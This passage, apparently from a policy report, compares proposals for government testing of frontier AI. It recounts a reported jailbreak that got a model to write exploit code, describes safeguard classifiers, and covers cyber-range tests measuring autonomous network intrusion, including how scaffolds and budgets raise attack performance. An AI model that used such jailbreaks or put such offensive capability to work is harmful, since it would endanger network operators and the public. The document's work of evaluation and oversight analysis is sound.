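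The evaluation would have a deadline, which OpenAI would let Congress set. If CAISSI missed it for lack of staff, computers or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from waiting indefinitely for an understaffed agency, but it also lets whoever controls CAISSI's budget make the requirement ineffective. If a proper test takes ten weeks and the law allows six, developers could release every model before its results are ready. A future administration could cause such delays by cutting staff, without repealing the law.

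OpenAI partly answers this by asking for funding to come before the duties, but an agency can later lose capacity. Its blueprint also has no rule for delays that a developer causes by handing over the model late or answering questions slowly. A statute could easily fix this by starting the time limit only when the testers have what they need.

Other parts of the plan give the government some leverage. CAISSI would write standards for private assessors, certify them and give them grants. Developers would need an annual compliance audit and regular technical assessments of their models and internal practices. They would face penalties for breaking their reporting and safety duties. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only after it had been through a recognised evaluation, so a developer that took advantage of a missed deadline might lose its government customers until the test was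 finished.

### Anthropic's design: outside evaluators and an agency that can act on them

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover more models than the state laws do, because its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is a tenth of theirs. The framework also has revenue and research spending tests, and with these included, The Next Web expects it to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

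The duties cover four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen any of the other three. They cover hacking whether or not a human directs it, which avoids the gap in the state laws. A developer would have to test for all four and publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would also have to publish a system card (a description of the model's abilities, tests and limits) when it releases a significantly more capable model or weakens a model's safeguards. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the government.

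Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then state in a published review whether the redactions were justified and whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. The developer could protect confidential information but could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator wrote.

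Developers might look for the evaluator that asks the least of them. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests licensing evaluators. This role for government resembles CAISSI's certification of assessors in OpenAI's plan, though Anthropic adds that a public agency could eventually do the evaluators' work itself.

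The agency would review these documents and look for one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a proper job.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with its safeguards in place.

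The rule about time and access gives a developer in a hurry a reason not to rush its evaluator. After finding a violation, the agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Separately, fines for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, so they would not become trivial as a company grew.

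Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders when a catastrophe looks imminent. It might be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly to a judge. Legislators could combine these options or start with a lighter version. Two legislatures could therefore both claim to have adopted Anthropic's framework even if only one of them let its agency withdraw a model immediately, without suing first.

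Under the framework, the agency does not approve models before launch. The system card comes out with the model, and the evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, which may be months old. This makes the system closer to product recall than to aircraft certification, the comparison Amodei favours. It also weakens Sacks's prediction of long queues, because no model would have to wait for approval. But the public could be using a dangerous model before any outsider had examined it.

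Limiting the agency to the four violations also has a drawback. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a hostile group is using a model in a way that neither the developer nor the evaluator foresaw. If both had concluded that the risk was low, and the evaluator was competent and had enough time, the agency would have no violation to cite.

### How the US government stopped Fable

In June 2026 the US government blocked a frontier model without any of these procedures. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. It also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the US government and AISI were among those who tried to break Fable's safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak,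 meaning a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large American banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals. Axios' sources said the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in time, so it cut off all of them.

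The department relied on its power under export control law to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law novel. The department had not previously treated a model itself as a controlled item. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The pending Remote Access Security Act suggests that some members of Congress think the department still lacks the power to control remote use.

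Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

The technical evidence looks weak, though most of what is public comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also says that CAISSI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, another part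 of the department stopped the model over safeguards that the government's own AI testers thought well of, and no procedure required anyone to consult those testers first.

The department let some trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. On the same day Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Some of these commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing with officials, but a company trying to get its main product back is in a weak position to refuse.

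Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials and developers a common way to argue about whether a model should be stopped, though it would not settle who has the authority to stop it.

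### The same discovery under each design

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force, a large developer tests a new model in a cyber range. Without human help, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network that has up-to-date software and active monitoring. Nobody is hurt, and the developer plans to release the model on 1 May.

| Arrangement | Who outside the company learns of it | By when | Who can stop the release |
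|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | State officials and the public | 1 May, or perhaps earlier in a quarterly report | Only the developer |
| White House Accord | The external auditor | No fixed date | Only the developer |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISSI, then the public | Before 1 May, if CAISSI finishes in time | Only the developer |
| Anthropic's proposal | The public and an independent evaluator | 1 May for the public; the evaluator's next review for the evaluator | An agency or a court, after one of the four violations |
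| Export controls, as used on Fable | Any official who hears of it | No fixed date | The Commerce Department, at once |

The state laws work more slowly in this example than their 72-hour deadline suggests. That deadline applies to incidents, and the engrossed Illinois text requires an incident to involve actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, so a successful break-in on a cyber range would not count. Illinois also requires a confidential summary every three months of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Latham & Watkins lists this among the duties Illinois shares with California, New York or both. But the danger in this example comes mostly from future customers, so the developer could reasonably leave it out of the summary. State officials might then read about the hospital network on 1 May, at the same time as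 the public.

Under the Accord, the company's internal team should find out at once and its board committee eventually. The auditor finds out if its contract covers that model at the time. Any of them may object, but the company decides. The government might find out earlier through its separate voluntary review. Newsday reports that this review can last up to a month before a model's release.

Of the proposals in the table, only OpenAI's would require by law that government testers get the model before release. CAISSI could repeat the test, check whether the safeguards stop a customer from doing the same thing, and recommend a delay, but it could not enforce one. Under Anthropic's proposal, the system card would describe the result on 1 May, and an agency could act if the developer or the evaluator judged that the safeguards left a significant risk. By then, customers might have been using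 the model for weeks.

Legislators could combine the two designs by having CAISSI serve as the independent evaluator and finish its work before release. If CAISSI found significant risk, the agency could then go to court before anyone outside the company had the model. Anthropic's framework already allows for a government evaluator, so it would need little rewriting. But models would again have to queue for evaluation, which neither company wants, and CAISSI would need to be good enough to justify the wait.

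Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, would tie testing less closely to the release date. She told Axios that companies have such strong reasons to launch quickly that any test before release is likely to be rushed. She would have outsiders assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. In the hospital example, the outsiders would learn of the result within about three months, even if the developer never planned to sell the model. Regular assessments would also cover misuse by the company's own staff and theft by a foreign government, both of which can happen before release.

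### Does an agency need the power to block?

Critics of a purely advisory body doubt that a developer would take unwelcome advice. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, compares the government to a referee, who must be separate from the players, and argues that it should have the authority even though its abilities are limited today. Advice does give a developer a reason to comply if customers, courts and government buyers act on it. But the developer most likely to ignore CAISSI is one that thinks the danger is exaggerated and is losing customers to a faster rival, and bad publicity may hurt such a company less than waiting would.

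Recent experience doesn't clearly show whether voluntary requests are enough without the threat of an order. In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported, and the company agreed without an order. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take Anthropic's best models off the market, so it had good reason to expect that a refusal might lead to an order. CAISSI's advice might carry similar weight, since CAISSI is part of the department that issued the Fable order.

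The fear that a blocking agency would be slow applies to one that must approve every model before release, which the agency Anthropic proposes would not have to do. The Fable order shows that officials can move very fast. Their speed was part of the problem, because a few hours left no time to discover that other models could do the same thing. Slowness is a bigger danger if an agency must win a lawsuit during an attack. Temporary orders that lapse unless a court confirms them seem a sensible answer.

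Political abuse is the more serious worry. When the government stopped Fable, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, as The Next Web notes. Nobody has published evidence that this dispute led to the order, and the model's hacking abilities could also explain it. But because the letter gave no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. The administration also kept its voluntary review framework confidential. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent Trump a coalition letter urging him to publish it.

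Denying CAISSI a veto would not remove this danger, because the government can already block models by other means. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, lists existing laws that officials might use against a dangerous model. It considers the export regulations, the Defense Production Act and the president's emergency economic powers among the most promising. Congress wrote none of these with frontier models in mind, so they contain no rules about what evidence officials need or how to compare one model with another.

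Anthropic's restrictions would probably have prevented the Fable order. Amazon's report was not an independent evaluation, so it could not by itself have triggered any of the four violations. The rule on equal treatment would also have forced the agency to explain why it was acting against Fable and not against other models that could produce the same code. With a much worse jailbreak, the agency could lose valuable days under the same restrictions while an evaluator repeated the test. That delay seems acceptable if the agency can get a temporary order in an emergency. But Anthropic's enforcement provisions do not limit the export powers, so unless Congress also limited those powers, the commerce secretary could ignore the new agency and send another letter.

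## How a government gets a model to test

Congress has never passed a law that requires developers to provide frontier models for testing. American officials rely on agreements, requests and, since June 2026, an executive order that invites developers to take part. Britain also relies on agreements, while the EU can demand access by law. How a government gets a model affects the quality of the test, because a developer that provides its model voluntarily can choose which version to send and how long before launch.

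### What testers need from a developer

Testers can learn something from an ordinary customer account, but it gives them the whole product, including instructions that the developer adds to each conversation and filters that inspect requests and replies. These can distort a test. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous hacking requests. It deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. When a classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester measuring Fable 5's hacking ability through a customer account would therefore get some of the answers from Opus 4.8.

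To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, when the model refuses to write attack code, they can't tell whether it is unable to write the code or only trained to refuse. They also need the version customers will get, so they can test its safeguards.

Poor documentation can lead testers to underestimate or overestimate a model. If they don't know which prompts and software tools get the best work out of it, they will probably underestimate it. They may overestimate it if they don't know what was in its training data, which might include the test problems and their solutions.

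Computing time matters because AI agents often succeed at a hard task only some of the time. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in one out of 20 independent attempts, on average. Testers with enough computing time for 10 attempts have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. With 60 attempts, the chance rises to about 95 percent. The team with 10 attempts would most likely see the model fail every time, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed.

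Most of these shortages make a model look safer than it is. Rost contrasts model testing with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material. Model testers have no such physical evidence, so a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if they had poor access.

### Voluntary agreements

CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre called CAISI until autumn 2026, has testing agreements with five American developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the centre has since renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not among the five.

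NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, do research with the developers and run tests in classified settings. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government, regularly gives feedback. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

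That total is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by how long the testers had or which version they received. NIST also did not mention in its announcement a minimum period of access or a penalty for sending a model late or not at all. If a developer declines, CAISI can still test the model as a customer after release, with all the drawbacks of a customer account, or download it if the developer publishes the weights.

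AISI depends on goodwill too. Ministers created it without legislation, and Rost notes that developers can stop cooperating at any time. If a developer refuses to provide a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost therefore gives AISI the lowest rating, "failing", for its power to correct or halt the systems it examines. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluation compulsory, but it had not passed by early 2026.

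The rating is a fair judgement of AISI's powers but a poor guide to how much access AISI gets in practice. Developers do cooperate, and AISI was among the bodies that tried to break Fable's safeguards before launch. But because refusals can stay private, outsiders don't know how often developers refuse or which models AISI never saw. Requiring developers to disclose refusals would burden them very little and would not force them to hand over a model.

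### What developers promise in their own policies

Many developers published safety frameworks before any state law required them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria, giving each a percentage for how firmly and specifically the company commits. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

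One criterion covers sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent on it, Amazon 75, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25 percent or less. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the "ASL-2" level in its policy, and to share worrying findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with organisations such as the AI safety institutes. G42 promised to give its own government more detailed information. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it would share but named the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". OpenAI mentioned working with governments without saying what it would tell them.

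Even the strongest of these promises commits a company only to informing officials, which is much less than giving them access to a model to test. Companies also keep control over outside testing. None of the 12 companies scored above 25 percent for letting outsiders help design or check its evaluations, and all 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

The scores are a poor guide to what companies do, as Stelling and colleagues warn. OpenAI scored 10 percent, but in 2026 it gave CAISSI its GPT-5.6 model and sent technical staff to answer questions. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted documents, but nine months later it signed an agreement with CAISSI. Anthropic's high score may be out of date, because the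 company issued a new version of its policy while the researchers were writing.

A written promise is most useful when a company and the government are on bad terms, because the company can quietly end an informal practice. California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal force by allowing fines when a large developer breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The possibility of fines also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to share information "as appropriate".

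### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, created another route to testing for models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. The Commerce Department is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI.

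A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides after consulting the head of CISA and White House advisers on cybersecurity and science. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

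Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be following the procedure. The 30 days apply only to models already designated as covered. Officials need some access before designation to run the benchmark, but the order doesn't specify how much or for how long. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Testers could continue working between those two releases if the developer lets them.

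Developers have little chance of contesting a designation. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the record is classified and that the order defines no standard for the decision. This matters less as long as a developer that dislikes its designation can withhold the model.

Officials finished the framework in early August but have kept it secret, even in a public-records lawsuit described in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Most of what is known about it comes from people who attended White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit who can use it and log their access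 in detail. The framework will probably leave out developers with less advanced models.

Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes the results more relevant, since further training can change what a model does, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find. It is probably worth waiting for a late version to test safeguards, because attackers will face the finished filters. Testers could measure hacking ability on an earlier version and repeat a few of the tests on the final one.

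The framework excludes open models, and Axios reported that it expressly avoids restricting them after release. Testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall published weights. If officials miss a problem in a closed model, they can still ask the developer to add a filter or withdraw the model. CAISI can test an open model after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then the results can only help defenders prepare. Including open models would still have had a limited effect, since Chinese developers would have little reason to join a voluntary American programme.

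The framework could also affect Britain. When Axios published *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning research and advocacy group Center for American Progress, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the secrecy still left unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework does, AISI could lose early access to the American models that make up much of the frontier.

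Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft Trump had backed away from in May allowed 90 days of access instead of 30. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. If these were the same draft, the shorter window was one of the few changes.

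### Can a developer refuse?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would permit it. The clause gives developers limited protection. It covers only that section, another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, and a third says the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government. Anthropic therefore could not have used the order to overturn the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Fable ten days later.

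GPT-5.6 went through the voluntary system while officials were still designing the framework. After OpenAI showed the model to federal agencies, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit the release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first such request to an American developer before a release. OpenAI agreed, but Cybersecurity Dive quotes the company as objecting to making this kind of process "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

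CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. In early July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source, that the administration had given the company permission for a general launch. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in a post that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

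The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Fable are an implicit threat to every other developer. The threat is believable, and Lutnick's wording supports the argument. However, neither case shows what happens to a developer that refuses to share a model, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both shared theirs. Officials tested Fable before its launch and still forced it off the market three days after release, and OpenAI had to delay its general launch after showing GPT-5.6 to the government. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it should show officials as little as possible, or that refusing would be even riskier. A published rule on what the government may do after seeing a model would make it easier for developers to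 volunteer one.

### Legal powers to demand a model

The EU has the clearest legal power to obtain a model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from a provider of a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the law. Under Article 92, it can demand access to the model itself, through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including source code. This power seems broad enough to include a version with its safeguards removed, although the article doesn't mention one. A provider that withholds access can face the fines described earlier.

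By early December 2026 these powers had been in force for only four months, which is little time to learn how much access providers will give or how a court would treat a refusal. Rost found serious delays in enforcing the Act. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both of their required national authorities. These delays matter less here because the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

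The EU's powers suit an investigation of a model already on sale better than a quick check in the weeks before launch, so they do not replace testing before release. The Office must consult representatives of the member states before it evaluates a model, and it may also hold talks with the provider first. The Commission's request for access must give reasons and a deadline. The provider does not have to delay its launch during these steps. A developer could also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe, though it would lose a large market.

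American officials have used legal pressure less directly to obtain access. In its letter lifting the controls on Fable and Mythos, the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's promises of cooperation as a reason, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). These included working with the government on how to release future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic presents its offer of early access as part of a partnership, but the wider set of promises is now backed by a legal threat.

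That threat may be weaker than it looks because remote use of software has not usually counted as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, for a foreign national inside the US, the export rules apply when someone releases technology or source code to that person, and a Fable user never sees the model's parameters or code. In 2016 the department said that potential access alone does not count as a release.

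The department could answer that a foreign laboratory might ask Fable huge numbers of questions and train a rival model on the replies, a technique called distillation. But the rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues from this comparison that the possibility of distillation alone is not enough to bring Fable under the rules. If a court agreed, Anthropic would have less reason to fear new controls, and its future cooperation would depend more on goodwill.

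### What fits into 30 days

A simple example shows how a late start affects testing. Suppose CAISSI has 30 days before a fixed release date and completes each step before starting the next. Setup takes five days, during which CAISSI moves the model to secure computers, controls and logs access, and checks that the test tools work. Tests then take 14 days: six on hacking, four on biological and chemical weapons, and four on safeguards. Every seven days of test runs need three days of analysis, so analysis takes six days. The last five days are for review, in which other agencies check the findings and the developer responds and repairs any weak safeguards. These figures are assumptions, and real tests could take more or less time.

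If the model arrives a week late, setup and review still take five days each. That leaves 13 days for test runs and analysis.

| Stage | Access on time | Access a week late |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 5 days | 5 days |
| Test runs | 14 days | 9 days |
| Analysis | 6 days | 4 days |
| Review | 5 days | 5 days |
| Total | 30 days | 23 days |

The testers lose 23 percent of their access but 36 percent of their test runs. They could save the five days by dropping the weapons tests and a day of hacking tests, but CAISSI would then have no findings on weapons. They could instead cut every test by about a third. In the earlier example of a model that breaks into a network once in 20 attempts, they would then have time for about 39 attempts instead of 60, and their chance of never seeing a success would rise from about 5 percent to about 14 percent.

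Skipping the review would not solve the problem, because setup, 14 days of runs and six days of analysis already take 25 days. The developer would also get the findings too late to fix anything before launch. More computers would let testers run more attempts at once, but people would still have to set up the model and check the results.

For a closed model, it is probably best to keep the safeguards tests and postpone some capability tests. Attackers can start working on the safeguards on the day of release. Capability tests can wait because CAISI's agreements allow it to continue testing after release, and the developer can still restrict the model if the results are bad. Testers should first postpone tests in the subjects where the developer's earlier models were weakest. Postponing capability tests would be a much worse choice for an open-weight model, because the developer could not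 withdraw it after release.

Under the same assumptions, the 90 days in the earlier draft would allow 56 days of test runs. Losing a week would remove five of those days, or about 9 percent. But testers would have to start on an early version of the model, and waiting three months would be expensive for a developer whose rivals were releasing new models.

A limited release can recover some of the lost time without withholding the model from everyone. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and set the general launch for 9 July, 13 days later. CAISSI finished its additional testing between those dates. In the example, 13 extra days would more than make up for the lost week, and trusted partners could use the model during that time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

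## How security tests are built and what they show

A security test turns a real-world danger into a number, such as three successes in 10 attempts. Testers make many choices along the way, most of which can raise or lower the number even if the model stays the same. AISI's work on hacking is a good example because the institute has published the design, budgets and results of several cyber ranges. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has repeatedly had to replace its hacking tests with harder ones.

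### From a threat to a task

The designer of a security test has to decide who the attacker is, what the target is and how much of the work the model does, because "Could this model help hackers?" is too vague to test. OpenAI, for example, rates a model as "Critical" for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. A chatbot that helped a beginner use old malware would meet neither description, but it might still worry a government. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* deals with that threat, and a test for that threat has to measure what unskilled people achieve with the model.

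The designer then turns the threat into tasks that software can mark. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. The model passes only if it finds the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level flag tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of its attempts.

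Flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines and recover when a step fails. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can do this. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and takes seven steps to attack. Both networks are small and weakly defended. The model starts with access to them, so neither range tests whether it could break in from outside.

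### Setting a baseline

A score of 22 steps out of 32 is hard to interpret without a comparison. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. For its suite of shorter hacking tasks, it timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI can use these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

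In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The estimated pace of improvement is probably more reliable than the horizon of any one model. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software tests by the research non-profit METR. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. If the estimated times for those six tasks are too high, the best models' horizons are too.

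An older model can also serve as a baseline. If it fails a test that a new model passes, the test was not trivial, and the difference shows progress that a human baseline would not. The comparison is fair only if both models had the same tools and the same amount of computing.

### Getting the model's best performance

Testers next choose a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. They also set a budget, usually in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The model must stop when it reaches the limit, even if it is making good progress.

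*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how token budgets affect the scores of up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and hacking. Most of the researchers work at AISI. They allowed about 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. When a transcript grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could continue. Models could also submit answers repeatedly. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several sets of tasks, including hacking, and newer models reached higher scores than older ones when budgets were large. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look only slightly better than an old one.

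On the hacking tasks, the models could use up to 50 million tokens for a flag and 100 million for The Last Ones. They also received automatic confirmation when they succeeded, which is reasonable for hacking because an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their progress rose log-linearly with the token budget, meaning that multiplying the budget by a fixed amount always added about the same number of steps. If going from one million tokens to 10 million added five steps, going from 10 million to 100 million would add about five more. Each further step takes more tokens than the last, but the testers found no budget beyond which more tokens stopped helping.

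Many short runs are not a substitute for a few long ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks where a model's earlier actions change what it works on next, as in software engineering. Breaking into a network is that kind of task, because a model that starts again loses the access it has already gained.

The scaffold, the software added around a model, can matter as much as the budget. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their performance in simulated attacks. Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding such software to Sonnet 5 was enough to overturn the ranking. Testing only the plain version would have given false reassurance about a model that any attacker could easily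 improve.

Testers sometimes have a good reason not to measure a model's full capability. When AISI calculates time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that comparisons over time are fair, and it says this understates what the models can do. Tests with small budgets can also show what an attacker with little money could achieve. But to learn what a foreign intelligence service could do with a model, testers need to spend about as much as such a service would.

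### What The Last Ones showed

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps lets AISI compare models that never finish, which a pass-or-fail score would not. But step counts still need interpretation. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result gives almost no evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

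Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three of 10. Both versions had the same name, so a test result can go out of date before the developer announces another model.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once it had access. It did not draw the same conclusion about well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no one looking for intruders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

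### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges to find out. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and protections that a careful company would use, such as a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for malicious activity.

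AISI deliberately built a way into its earlier ranges, but not into Zero Energy. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without instructions on how to do it. This setup is close to the one in OpenAI's description of a Critical model, which needs only a general goal.

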